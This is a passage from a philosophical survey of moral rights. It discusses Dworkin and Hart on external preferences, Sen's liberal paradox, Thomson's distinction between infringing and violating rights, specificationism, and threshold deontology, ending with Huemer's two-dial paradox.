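Hart, in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), saw that Dworkin was trying to avoid such a ranking. Mill had defended certain liberties as essential to human well-being, whereas Dworkin counted as rights the liberties that prejudice was likely to threaten. Hart pointed out that people's rights would then depend on which prejudices happened to be common. As a society became more tolerant, its members would have fewer rights, not just less need to assert them, and their rights would "wither away" like the state in Marx.

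Because the theory was designed to correct a fault in arguments about welfare, it also seemed to give people no rights against a tyrant who never claimed to serve the general welfare. Dworkin answered that nobody needs a special theory of rights to condemn Nero, since no plausible account of the general good supported his crimes. In Dworkin's view, we need a distinct idea of rights only when harming some people seems to make the community better off. He also allowed that some rights might belong in every acceptable political theory, though they would need a different argument.

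Dworkin also claimed, in *Taking Rights Seriously*, that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. His example was a proposed swimming pool that people who do not swim support. Hart replied that the swimmer's and the non-swimmer's preferences each count once, and that ignoring the non-swimmer's would treat him as less than an equal. Dworkin then stopped insisting on the phrase "double counting", but denied that preferences work like votes. He argued that a person who votes for a neighbour's project has used up his vote, whereas a person who reports a preference for it keeps the full influence of his other preferences.

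Hart also observed that external preferences can favour a minority. When Parliament reformed the law against homosexual relationships in England in 1967, the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive. Dworkin objected to treating the popularity of a view as part of the case for it, not to people voting for what they think just. The liberals' argument that the old law was unjust would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with it.

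This is a good answer about 1967, when the reformers could argue from justice, but it works less well for the sect. Suppose the 90 neighbours want quiet, and 50 people elsewhere in the town, who never attend the meetings, would be sorry to see them end, a preference worth 2 units each. Counting everyone, the meetings survive by 300 to 270. The filter removes the 100 units of sympathy, and the believers lose by 270 to 200. The right to moral independence does not help them either, because they lose to a wish for quiet and not to contempt.

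Hart's strongest objection was to the idea that familiar liberties are really rights to equal treatment. If inequality were the only thing wrong with banning one religion, a tyrant could fix this by banning them all. Dworkin replied that such a tyrant would be wicked by any standard, and that an appeal to equality is still the natural objection when a policy benefits most people at the expense of a few. But an ordinary council can produce a milder version of Hart's case by closing every meeting hall in town to reduce noise. The council treats nobody with contempt, but believers lose as much as if it had closed only their halls.

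According to Regan, most people support protecting free speech partly because laws against speech are often passed for bad reasons, but the more basic reason seems to be that wanting to speak one's mind is specially important. He suggested that the best theory might give some preferences extra weight and exclude others. This would protect the sect better than either device alone. The neighbours' disapproval would not count, however many there were, and it would take more than 100 neighbours who wanted quiet to outweigh the believers' 300 units.

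### Sen's liberal paradox

In the sect's case, some people gain from restricting a liberty and others lose. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) found that liberty can conflict even with what everybody wants. He began from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. For example, if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white.

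His best-known example concerns a single copy of a book, which the economics website Econlib identifies as *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but in the words of a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), "his desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption", so he would rather Prude had to read it.

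| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose we want to rank the three outcomes from the point of view of society, while respecting each man's liberty to decide what he himself reads. We also accept the Pareto principle, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) states as the requirement that if each individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first. The ranking then runs into trouble:

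1. If the choice is between Prude's reading the book and nobody's reading it, Prude should decide. He prefers nobody, so it is better that nobody reads it than that Prude does.
2. If the choice is between Lewd's reading the book and nobody's reading it, Lewd should decide. He prefers to read it, so it is better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does.
3. Both men prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's reading it, so it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does.

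Whichever outcome society chooses, another is better. Sen proved more generally that no method of ranking outcomes can respect unanimous preferences, give at least two people the final say over one personal choice each, and work whatever preferences people have. In a later reply to critics, he labelled these conditions P (the Pareto principle), L (liberalism) and U (unrestricted domain).

The result is surprising because unanimity is a much weaker principle than utilitarianism. Critics of utilitarianism usually complain that it sacrifices some people's interests for other people's gain, but here both Prude and Lewd prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. A utilitarian who counts all preferences therefore has to rank Prude reading it higher.

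One way to avoid the cycle is to give up the third condition and assume that people do not have preferences like these. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) lists such restrictions among the standard solutions. If neither man cared what the other read, there would be no cycle. But many people do care what others read, and a theory of liberty is most useful in those cases.

Excluding external preferences has the same effect, while still recognising that people have them. Prude's only personal preference is not to read the book, and Lewd's is to read it. Counting only these preferences, both men do better if Lewd reads it than if Prude does, which reverses step 3. The ranking is then consistent, with Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last. The unanimous preference for Prude reading it came entirely from each man's interest in what the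 other read.

Other solutions leave the meddlesome preferences alone. Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd does not. Each would be using his liberty, and each would prefer the result. But Prude would still rather not read the book, so somebody would have to check that he did, and a liberal may not want courts to enforce such agreements. Another solution is to treat rights as Nozick did, as limits on what anyone may do rather than as part of a ranking of outcomes. Lewd may then read the book and Prude may decline to, even though both would have preferred the reverse. This is consistent, but it accepts that people who respect each other's rights may end up with an outcome that they all like less than an available alternative.

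### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The filter excludes one kind of reason because counting it would be unfair. Raz had the more general idea of an exclusionary reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights defines as a second-order reason not to act on some first-order reason. In one of his examples, a man promises his wife that he will plan the weekend according to his own wishes, whatever he thinks she might want. He would normally have good reason to consider her wishes, but the promise means that he should not base his decision on them, even if he discovers that she longs to go to the seaside. It does this without making her wishes less important or giving his own more weight.

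Exclusion of this kind is common in law and politics. Scanlon's *Rights, Goals and Fairness* (1978) notes that limits on authority often restrict the reasons someone may act on as well as the acts themselves, and gives freedom of expression as an example. A city may clear a square because a crowd is blocking an ambulance, but not because the mayor dislikes the speeches.

Raz's idea could give the sect more protection than Dworkin's filter does. The man's promise excludes his wife's wishes although there is nothing wrong with them. Similarly, a right to worship might exclude the neighbours' ordinary convenience as well as their contempt, and the ban would then fail even if they only wanted to sleep. But anyone who argues this must explain why worship excludes convenience when playing cards does not. The natural explanation is that worship matters more in people's lives, which is the kind of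 claim Hart thought Dworkin had tried to do without.

A right can give way only if it does not exclude every opposing reason. Brink points out that rights which do exclude every opposing reason are resultant rights, in effect final verdicts. If the believers' right excludes contempt and convenience as reasons for closing the hall, but not danger to life, the council can still close it during an epidemic. The right then defeats some reasons outright but has to be weighed against others.

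### How strong a right has to be

These accounts all rest on the assumption that a right defeats at least some opposing considerations just because it is a right. Rumbold (2018), in *Towards a More Particularist View of Rights’ Stringency*, questions this assumption. He defines the stringency of a right as the range of considerations it defeats in settling what someone ought to do. An absolute right defeats every other consideration, while a minimally stringent right defeats only one kind. A right with no stringency would still be a reason to do what it requires, but would never settle the matter by itself.

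Rumbold distinguishes two claims that philosophers tend to treat as one. The first is that we can tell something about how stringent a right is merely from its being a right. The second is that we can tell from this that it has at least some stringency. Without trying to prove either claim false, he argues that several of the main defences of the usual view have serious problems, and that it is at least possible for a right's stringency to depend on which right it is.

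For example, a man who has promised to meet a friend at six owes it to her to be there, and she has a right that he come. If he stops to help a stranger find the station and arrives at ten past, most people would think he did nothing wrong. Inferring that she never had the right seems odd, and so does thinking that her right must resemble a right against torture in strength. The definition of a claim-right leaves the strength of the duty open, so Rumbold's position is at least consistent with it.

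The argument does not depend on whether rights outweigh other reasons or exclude them. Rumbold thinks one can ask how stringent a particular right is in either case. If rights have extra weight, some may still have too little to outweigh anything, and if rights exclude other reasons, some may exclude none and only count in favour of an act.

His view casts doubt on the argument about Lexington Avenue. Dworkin inferred that he had no right to drive uptown from the fact that a small public benefit was enough to stop him. If even small benefits can override some rights, that inference fails, and he may have had a very weak right. A defender of Dworkin can answer that such a right would be useless in politics, where people assert rights to resist appeals to the general interest. That is a good reason to reserve the word "trump" for the stronger rights, but it does not show that all rights are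 strong. A believer who wants to keep the hall open therefore has to show both that she has a right to meet there and that this right is strong enough to defeat the council's reasons against it.

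## Whether a right can be justifiably overridden, and what is then owed

A right that is justifiably overridden may still affect what is owed afterwards. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gave the best-known example. A hiker caught in a blizzard high in the mountains smashes a window to get into a stranger's cabin, which is locked and boarded up for the winter. She shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm.

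Hardly anyone thinks the hiker should have frozen outside. But Feinberg expected almost everyone to agree that she owes the owner compensation for the window, food and furniture, and he thought it would also be appropriate for her to express gratitude and regret. This is puzzling, because people who act permissibly do not usually have to make amends.

Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, set out the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true:

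1. The owner has an exclusive right to the use of the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without his permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without his permission.
4. It is permissible for the hiker to use it without his permission.

### Infringing a right without violating it

Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Someone who acts against a right infringes it, but violates it only if the act is wrong or unjust. A right is absolute, in her sense, if nobody can infringe it without violating it.

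In Thomson's example, a child will die unless he gets some protein quickly. The only source is a steak in a locked freezer on the porch of a rich neighbour, who is away for the weekend and cannot be reached. Thomson thought she could break in and take the steak, but would have to pay for it and for the damage to the freezer. In her view, this debt shows conclusively that the neighbour had a right that she not do it. Feinberg reasoned the same way about the cabin. If the hiker had infringed no right, the owner might deserve her sympathy or charity, but she would not owe him compensation.

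The distinction also applies to killing. Suppose a man drives a tank at you with a baby strapped to the front, and you can save yourself only by blowing up the tank. Thomson thought you may do so. According to Feinberg, you would owe the driver's family nothing, but you would have a strong obligation to make amends somehow to the baby's parents, because you had infringed the baby's right to life.

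### Rights with exceptions built in

Specificationists give up the first of the four claims. They hold that the owner has a right that nobody use his cabin except in certain circumstances, such as when someone would otherwise die. The hiker therefore infringes no right. Shafer-Landau argued that if there are any moral rights, all of them are absolute, though they protect less than people tend to suppose. Oberdiek (2010), in *Specifying Constitutional Rights*, similarly holds that the right not to be killed is really a right not to be killed unjustly.

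This makes the connection between rights and duties simple. Shafer-Landau thought that having a full duty not to do something means, or directly implies, that one may not do it. If so, it makes no sense to say that the hiker both has a duty to stay out and may go in.

#### Whether anyone could know what these rights are

Thomson tried to write a full statement of the right not to be killed. The statement would need exceptions for a villain attacking in a tank, a man who attacks because of a hallucination, the baby, and the workman on the side track in Foot's tram case. She asked where the list would end and whether anybody knew what right it described.

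Feinberg thought that a full statement would take at least a book, and that people who readily agree that everyone has a right to life would divide into "a hundred quarreling sects" over exceptions such as capital punishment. Such disagreement makes it harder to maintain that human rights are self-evident.

Shafer-Landau replied that a right can exist even if nobody knows its full extent. We can know that the owner's right does not cover the blizzard case without knowing every other exception, just as we can know that a town is in France without knowing exactly where the border runs. Thomson's theory also leaves much unknown, because nobody can list every circumstance in which a person may infringe a right. Shafer-Landau pointed out that working out what a right contains is the same problem as working out when people may infringe it.

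This seems a good answer to the charge of ignorance, but people also need to be able to claim their rights and teach them to others. Oberdiek accepts that general phrases such as "the right to privacy" are useful placeholders, because nobody can work out every moral question from the beginning.

#### Whether they could explain anything

People appeal to rights to explain why an act is right or wrong. Thomson objected that specificationists first have to decide whether the hiker may enter the cabin and then define the owner's right to match, so they cannot explain why she may enter by saying that the owner has no right against it. The circularity is especially clear if he has only a right against *unjust* entry. The explanation is then that the hiker does not act unjustly because she does not act unjustly.

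Shafer-Landau answered that the exceptions might be few and general. Suppose people have a right that nobody use their property without consent unless that is the only way to save a life. Together with the facts about the blizzard, this principle implies that the hiker may enter. It also implies that Thomson may take the steak, without anyone having to decide that case first. A new case might force a change in the principle, but that is true of any principle in ethics.

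He also turned the objection against Thomson. On her theory, the hiker cannot tell whether she may go in just from knowing that the owner has a right, because this might be one of the occasions when she may infringe it. Thomson had noticed a similar difficulty. If "his right is overridden" means only that someone may infringe it, the phrase does not explain why they may. She thought anyone who used the phrase needed an independent account of what makes one right stronger than another.

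The simple principle, however, would let the hiker take the last of the food from an owner who was starving in the cabin with her. Adding an exception for owners in equal need solves that problem, but people would find the exception by judging the case, not by consulting the right. Montague (2015), in *Specification and Moral Rights*, argues that specified principles have no useful role in reaching conclusions about people's rights in particular situations.

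Oberdiek accepts much of this. He thinks a right is a conclusion we reach about what people may do after considering everything relevant, not a premise we argue from. The explanation then comes from the reasons behind the right, such as the owner's interest in his property and the hiker's interest in staying alive. This view is consistent, but it changes how people can use rights in an argument. A patient who tells an official not to read her medical records because she has a right to confidentiality would be giving her conclusion as her reason.

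#### Whether they leave the debt unexplained

If the hiker infringed no right, it is unclear why she has to pay. Shafer-Landau answered that people can owe money without infringing a right, as a driver does after filling up at a petrol station. He added that they can infringe a right, in Thomson's sense, without owing money, as when someone runs across a lawn to save a child from drowning next door. Thomson herself did not think that the tram driver who turns towards the workman would have to compensate the workman's heirs.

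The petrol station is not a very close comparison, because the cabin's owner, unlike the station's, offered nothing for sale. But a specificationist could say he has a right that nobody use his cabin, even in an emergency, without paying for the damage. *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013) objects that a hiker who paid would then have infringed no right, when in fact she owes amends because she wronged him. Suppose she leaves more than enough cash on the table and walks away without a word. On the specificationist's account, the owner would have no more to complain about than a hotelkeeper whose guest has paid the bill. Most people would think she should at least have left a note.

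The best reply is that something can matter morally without being part of a right. Shafer-Landau thought that considerations that don't shape a right still count, and can explain why a permissible act has a moral drawback. The hiker had to disregard the owner's wishes about who uses his cabin, which is a reason to write to him. The legal philosopher John Gardner, whose work Spafford discusses in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (2025), made the related argument that when a duty is broken, the reason behind it can remain and become a reason to compensate. A specificationist could adapt this by saying that the owner's interest in his furniture is a reason not to burn it and, once the hiker has burned it, a reason to replace it.

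Spafford also argues that infringing a right does not always create a duty to pay for the loss. In one of his cases, an unforeseeable computer fault sends a message from someone's account, giving another person permission to do something that turns out to be costly. Suppose such a message tells a friend of the cabin's owner that she may burn his furniture, and she does. She has infringed his right, but she had every reason to believe the message came from him, and Spafford thinks it would be unfair to make her bear the whole loss. He suggests she might still have a duty to apologise.

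So a debt is weaker evidence of an infringed right than Thomson believed. An apology may be better evidence, because people apologise for what they have done to somebody, whereas they can owe money for many reasons. Thomson's account still has the advantage of explaining the hiker's payment, regret and apology by a single fact, that she acted against the owner's right. Specificationists can explain all three, but their explanation is more complicated.

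### Rights that enter an argument and rights that come out of it

Brink thinks that people need the ideas of both a contributory right, which other considerations can outweigh, and a resultant right, which settles what may be done. In his terms, the cabin's owner has only a contributory right against the hiker.

Brink calls familiar rights such as privacy and free speech "large print" rights, and contrasts them with "fine print" rights, which include all the exceptions. We argue from large print rights to fine print rights. A fine print, or resultant, right is the conclusion that someone has an entitlement, so it cannot also be a reason for that conclusion.

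This also explains why all four of Shafer-Landau's claims seem true. If "right" and "duty" refer to contributory reasons, the first two claims are true, but the third does not follow, because a duty of this kind can be outweighed. If they refer to final verdicts, the third claim follows from the second, but the first is false. The contradiction arises only if one switches between these two meanings.

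Some disputes over whether rights can be overridden depend on the same ambiguity. The two officials both supported the quarantine. The one who thinks the travellers had no right to go free can say that it overrides no right, and the other can say that it does. If they also agree about what the authority owes the travellers afterwards, they disagree mainly about what to call a right.

The ambiguity can also mislead people. Brink suspects "a tacit switch" between the two ideas when someone claims both that rights are inviolable and that other considerations can override them. A politician might promise voters that free movement is absolute, and later defend a quarantine by saying that the right had exceptions all along. The promise was true only of the fine print right, but voters would reasonably have taken it to mean the large print one.

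A third official, who thinks the authority must release the travellers, has a real disagreement with the other two. Brink's distinction does not settle this disagreement, because the three still have to decide how much weight to give the travellers' claims.

Brink's account does not entirely settle the dispute between Thomson and the specificationists either. Brink thinks contributory rights explain why the hiker owes the owner something, and says he has seen no satisfactory explanation in terms of resultant rights alone. A specificationist could accept his account of the reasons but deny that an outweighed reason is a right. The best argument for calling it a right is that the duty was owed to the owner in particular. The hiker also acts against a reason if she gives up a fine view to reach the cabin in time, but nobody is owed an apology for that.

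### Conflicts between two people's rights

Feinberg observed that two absolute rights can no more conflict than an irresistible force can meet an immovable object. People who believe that rights conflict must therefore mean rights that can be overridden. In one of Brink's examples, a defendant's right to a fair trial requires a witness to disclose private information. If the court makes her testify, her contributory right to privacy still gives the judge a reason to forbid irrelevant questions and perhaps to clear the public gallery.

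Some conflicts are only apparent. Frances Kamm, in *Conflicts of Rights* (2002), considers a man who threatens to cut off someone's leg, and whose intended victim kills him in self-defence. If two people faced separate threats, one to a leg and the other to a life, Kamm would help the one whose life was in danger, which suggests that the right not to be killed is stronger. But the attacker's right is weaker than usual because he is a threat, at least for the purpose of stopping him, so comparing what each person stands to lose does not settle whether the victim may kill him.

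The qualification about stopping him matters because the villain does not simply lose his right to life by attacking. Thomson imagined that the villain's tank stalls and that he breaks both ankles climbing out. The victim was allowed to kill him a minute earlier, but is not allowed to now that there is no attack to stop. Nor may the victim, if he is a transplant surgeon, take the villain's organs to save five patients.

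Thomson also denied that a person's right to preserve their own life generally defeats another person's right not to be killed. Someone who is starving may not kill and eat a stranger. Similarly, the hiker may burn the owner's chairs, but if he were at home and the cabin could shelter only one of them, she could not drive him out into the snow, because the same need would then be set against a much stronger right.

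In the quarantine, the residents' claims to protection conflict with the travellers' claims to go free. Kamm's point about attackers could weaken the claims of at most the 50 infected travellers, who are dangerous through no fault of their own. The other 950 threaten nobody, so their rights against confinement keep their full strength. If the authority may confine them, it must be because enough is at stake for the residents.

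### What a government owes

When a government takes a family's land for a reservoir, it can end the family's ownership before it floods the land. The hiker has no such power and uses property that still belongs to its owner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights notes, ownership includes some immunity against losing one's rights over a thing, but this immunity may not completely block the state's power to take it. Specificationism fits this practice quite well. On this view, the family has a right to keep its land unless the state needs it for public use and pays for it.

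Schauer (2023), in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, points out that the state typically compensates people when it takes their property for a road, a school or a hospital. It typically pays them nothing when it restricts their speech because of a clear and present danger, or their religious practice because of a compelling public interest. Schauer asks why this is so and whether it should be.

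One explanation is that land has a market price and liberty does not. This may explain the practice but hardly justifies it, since courts set damages for wrongful imprisonment. Another is that restrictions on liberty often affect everybody, so each person gains from the limits on others. That is a reasonable defence of a rule against loud music at night, but not of confining a thousand travellers to benefit a million residents.

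On Thomson's account, the authority infringed the rights of the 950 healthy travellers even if it was right to confine them, and this is a reason to compensate them. It would be unfair to make the officials pay out of their own pockets, because they acted properly on the evidence they had. Spafford discusses a principle, based on Loren Lomasky's work, that those who benefit from infringing a right should bear the cost. He finds it plausible but denies that it always makes the infringer liable, because someone else may have benefited.

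In the quarantine, the residents received the benefit. If each of the 950 healthy travellers lost £3,000 in wages and expenses, compensating them all would cost £2.85 million, or £2.85 per resident. This seems a modest price for protection from a deadly disease. A specificationist can also accept this argument for compensation, because it depends on who gained and who lost, not on whether anyone infringed a right.

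The infected travellers may also have a claim to compensation. Thomson thought that a person who kills an innocent threat to save their own life owes compensation, and travellers who did not know they were infected are innocent threats. Their claim might be smaller, since illness would have kept some of them in bed anyway.

Offering compensation does not by itself justify the quarantine. If the travellers had only a right not to be confined without payment, a rich city could lock people up whenever it was willing to pay. The authority also has duties while the travellers are confined. If a reliable test becomes available in the second week, officials should use it and release everyone who is healthy. Thomson and the specificationists can agree on this, because confining healthy people is then no longer necessary to protect anyone.

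The two accounts differ more over the apology, which may matter more than the money to the traveller who missed her father's death. If the quarantine was justified, officials cannot truthfully tell her that they should have let her go. On Thomson's account, they can truthfully say that she had a right to leave, that they acted against it to save lives, and that they are sorry. On the specificationist account, they can explain their decision and express regret for her loss, but they would have to add that she never had a right to leave.

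## How great a public gain must be to override a right

Suppose the surgeon could save a million people, instead of five, by killing the healthy young man. A fatal disease is spreading, he alone is immune, and a cure can be made only from his organs. He has again refused. Many people who were sure that the surgeon may not kill him to save five are less sure about a million. If the surgeon still may not kill him, at least one right is absolute. Otherwise, even the right not to be killed gives way when enough is at stake, and the question is how much is enough.

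### An absolute right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology quotes Kant's extreme version of absolutism, "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth defended absolutism more carefully in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). The question of whether a right is absolute would be trivial if the right could include an exception for catastrophes. Gewirth therefore allowed only exceptions that ordinary people would recognise and that a moral principle supports, such as one for killing an attacker, and excluded any that mention the disastrous results of respecting the right.

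In Gewirth's example, terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a city unless Abrams, a young lawyer, publicly tortures his mother to death. They have already murdered several prominent residents, so people believe them. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, because a mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son. He chose a mother and son only to make the case as stark as possible, and he argued that all innocent people have an absolute right "not to be made the intended victims of a homicidal ...". The word "project" excludes emergencies like the tram driver's but plainly covers the surgeon's plan.

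Opponents of absolute rights usually argue that respecting any right could lead to disaster, and that disasters ought not to happen. Gewirth replied that torturing one's mother to death is unspeakably evil, and that unspeakable evils ought not to happen either. This is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that the disaster matters more, but it gives no reason to think the torture matters more. Gewirth therefore also needed to show that Abrams does not wrong the residents by refusing.

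Gewirth rejected three familiar arguments for this. The first is that Abrams does not intend the residents' deaths, but Gewirth, like Foot, thought that people can be responsible for deaths they only foresee. The second is that Abrams only lets the residents die, but someone who lets a man drown by refusing to throw him a rope can also be responsible for his death. The third is that torturing his mother would fail to respect her, but leaving thousands of people to die may also fail to respect them.

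Gewirth thought Abrams is excused because the city will be destroyed only if the terrorists then choose to destroy it. Under his "principle of the intervening action", a person is not morally responsible for a harm that results from their conduct only through someone else's later act, if the other person understands the situation and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. He compared Abrams with Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations. Gewirth held King's opponents responsible instead.

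### Whether the attackers' responsibility settles the matter

Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tested the principle by changing what the terrorists demand. Suppose they will destroy the city unless Abrams breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch. If he keeps the promise, the explosion still depends on their later choice, so the principle clears him of responsibility for it. But he obviously ought to miss lunch. Gewirth himself thought that people should break a fairly unimportant promise if this would stop someone from killing hostages. The terrorists would be equally responsible for the explosion in both cases, so the difference between torturing and missing lunch must be how terrible the torture is.

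Green also asked what the principle implies if Abrams gives in. He would then be killing his mother deliberately, and Pomona College's teaching notes point out that the principle seems to make him completely responsible for her death. The terrorists, who planned it and forced him into it, would not be responsible at all. One could restrict the principle to cases where someone refuses to violate a right, but the notes raise the question of why it should be reliable there if it gives the wrong answer elsewhere.

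The principle does not help the young man in any case, because a disease threatens the million and nobody later chooses to kill them. Gewirth also argued that nobody may protect people's rights by violating another right that is at least as important, however many people are on each side. This would protect the young man, but anyone who thinks a million lives might be enough to override his right already doubts it.

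Gewirth thought the authorities should try to save the city by negotiating and searching for the bombs. He also thought Abrams should remember that people who make such threats may break their word or make another demand. But Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) concludes that if nothing else will save the city, Abrams should apparently still refuse.

Other absolutists have admitted that refusing might also be wrong. According to Pomona College's *Nagel’s absolutism*, Thomas Nagel left open the possibility of "moral blind alleys", in which a person acts wrongly whatever they do. The surgeon would then do wrong whether he killed the young man or let a million people die. That may accurately describe how terrible the choice is, but it doesn't help him decide. Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality and people in them simply act. The Stanford Encyclopedia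 of Philosophy entry objects that morality and reason would then give no guidance just when the choice is hardest.

### Catastrophe and the ticking bomb

Nozick never decided whether his side constraints were absolute. As Brink notes, he mentioned in a footnote the possibility that they give way when enough is at stake, but did not endorse it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore endorsed it in a 1989 article on torture. On Moore's view, as Larry Alexander summarises it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once enough lives are at stake. The point at which this happens is the threshold.

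Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes Moore's view that the threshold for torturing an innocent person is very high, and that almost all, perhaps all, of the decisions a real interrogator faces fall short of it. Moore compared the threshold to the top of a dam, where the water can rise a long way without any effect before it spills over.

Philosophers usually test this position with the case of a ticking bomb. Officials have caught a terrorist who has hidden a nuclear bomb in a city, and they can find it in time only by torturing him. In a 1982 essay on torture, Michael Levin calls it "moral cowardice" to let millions die to spare the terrorist. He argues that anyone who accepts torture here has agreed to weigh innocent lives against the means of saving them, and so must also accept it to save 300 passengers on a plane, or 100, or 10.

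A believer in thresholds can reject that last step. People who would sell their house to pay for a child's operation are not committed to selling it to pay for a haircut. Similarly, someone can weigh lives against a right and still give the right so much weight that ten lives are too few to override it.

Levin's examples are also easier cases, because the person being tortured is guilty and can end the torture by talking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the officials have to torture an innocent person. We can suppose this is the terrorist's young daughter. She is not attacking anyone, so she has done nothing to weaken her right not to be tortured.

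Real officials would also know much less. Suppose they are 80 per cent sure they have the right man. If they do, there is an even chance that he knows where the bomb is, and if he knows, a one in four chance that he will tell them in time. Torture then has a 10 per cent chance of working. If the bomb threatens 500 people, torture saves 50 lives on average, but there is a one in five chance that the man had nothing to do with the plot. This uncertainty is one reason a person who accepts Moore's view can still support an absolute legal ban on torture.

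### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A fixed threshold is the same whatever officials do to the victim. A sliding threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A death counts as a loss of 1,000 units of welfare, the loss of a kidney as 100, and three weeks' confinement as 1. Both thresholds for killing are 50 lives because Nagel, in a passage that Cook quotes, gives the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one person to prevent them. The fixed threshold then requires a gain of more than 50 lives for any violation, while the sliding threshold requires a gain of more than 50 times the victim's loss.

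| What officials do to one person | Victim's loss | Gain needed with a fixed threshold | Gain needed with a sliding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 1,000 | More than 50 lives | More than 50 lives |
| Take a kidney | 100 | More than 50 lives | More than 5 lives |
| Confine for three weeks | 1 | More than 50 lives | More than a twentieth of a life |

The fixed threshold is hard to accept. It would stop a health authority from confining one healthy person for three weeks, even if that were the only way to save forty people. A threshold low enough to allow this would also allow officials to kill someone to save forty. Cook reasonably expects most people who believe in thresholds to set a lower one for lying than for murder.

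The sliding threshold gives a plausible answer about the quarantine. Confining one traveller at random prevents a tenth of a death on average, which is twice what the threshold requires. If only one traveller in two hundred were infected, confining one would prevent a hundredth of a death on average, which is too little. So the authority could confine a thousand travellers to save a hundred people but not to save ten. But this answer depends on requiring the gain to be 50 times the loss. Someone who required it to be 200 times the loss would reject both quarantines.

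Another question is whether each killing must pass the threshold separately. Suppose the surgeon can save 60 people by killing one person, and two more by killing another. If ordinary consequentialist reasoning takes over once the first killing is permissible, he may also kill the second person, but not if each killing must pass separately. The separate test fits better with the idea of a right, because overriding one person's claim not to be killed does not weaken another's.

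The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a sliding threshold gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which people count harm that they themselves do as especially bad, like Sen's position-dependent evaluation. The surgeon would count his own killings as fifty times worse than other deaths. Deontologists can still give a different reason for the extra weight, namely what the surgeon owes the young man.

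### Why one more life should matter

Alexander thinks that any threshold is arbitrary. If it takes a thousand lives to justify torturing an innocent person, it is fair to ask why the threshold is not nine hundred or two thousand. A threshold also seems to reward people for putting others in danger. Suppose the surgeon may kill the young man only if doing so saves at least fifty-one patients, and fifty are dying. If someone deliberately infects another person, the surgeon may kill the young man and cure all fifty-one. The new patient ends up as healthy as before, but the young man is dead because someone infected her.

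One could refuse to count dangers that people create in order to pass the threshold. This would stop the trick, but if the fifty-first patient caught the disease by chance, her arrival would still lead to the young man's death.

It is less strange that one more person should make the difference if the man's right works like a weight. When fifty people are dying, the reasons for and against killing him are then almost evenly balanced, so a small addition can tip the balance. Utilitarians also have to accept that a small difference can decide between two policies that would do almost equally well. Alexander's objection is stronger against Moore's dam, where fifty deaths have no effect on what the surgeon may do but a fifty-first makes the killing permissible.

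Brink agrees with Alexander that thresholds are arbitrary, because they give great importance to tiny differences near the line and ignore large differences elsewhere. But he denies that a right that can be overridden must give way at a precise point. Adding grains of sand eventually makes a heap, though no particular grain makes it one. Similarly, it can be clearly wrong to kill one person to save two and clearly permissible to kill one to save an enormous number, with no definite answer for some numbers in between.

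This is a good answer to the complaint about the fifty-first patient, but it does not explain why the unclear cases should lie around fifty rather than fifty thousand. Cook suggests setting thresholds democratically, by appeal to people's intuitions. That could give a society a rule that most of its members accept, but the young man might reasonably ask why other people's opinions determine how much his life counts. Perhaps nobody can do better than to judge the cases. Most people could not say exactly how much money would make up for a year of very dull work, but they know that a pound is too little and a million pounds is plenty.

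### Two wrongs that help everyone

Absolutists and believers in thresholds agree that a gain of twice the victim's loss does not justify violating a serious right. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argued that even this modest claim leads to a contradiction. In his example, Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two men, A and B, with electric shocks. She cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The left dial raises A's pain by 1 unit and lowers B's by 2. The right dial raises B's pain by 1 unit and lowers A's by 2.

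| What Mary turns | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Left dial only | −1 | +2 |
| Right dial only | +2 | −1 |
| Both dials | +1 | +1 |

Turning the left dial seems wrong because it tortures A more severely for B's benefit. Once Mary has turned it, turning the right dial seems wrong for the same reason, since it adds to B's pain for A's benefit. If each turn is wrong, it seems that she may not make both. But the two turns together leave both men better off and hurt nobody else. If one dial had the same combined effect, Mary clearly ought to turn it, and it is hard to believe that splitting the effect between two dials makes a moral difference. Huemer thought the only natural solution was the consequentialist one, that turning either dial is right.

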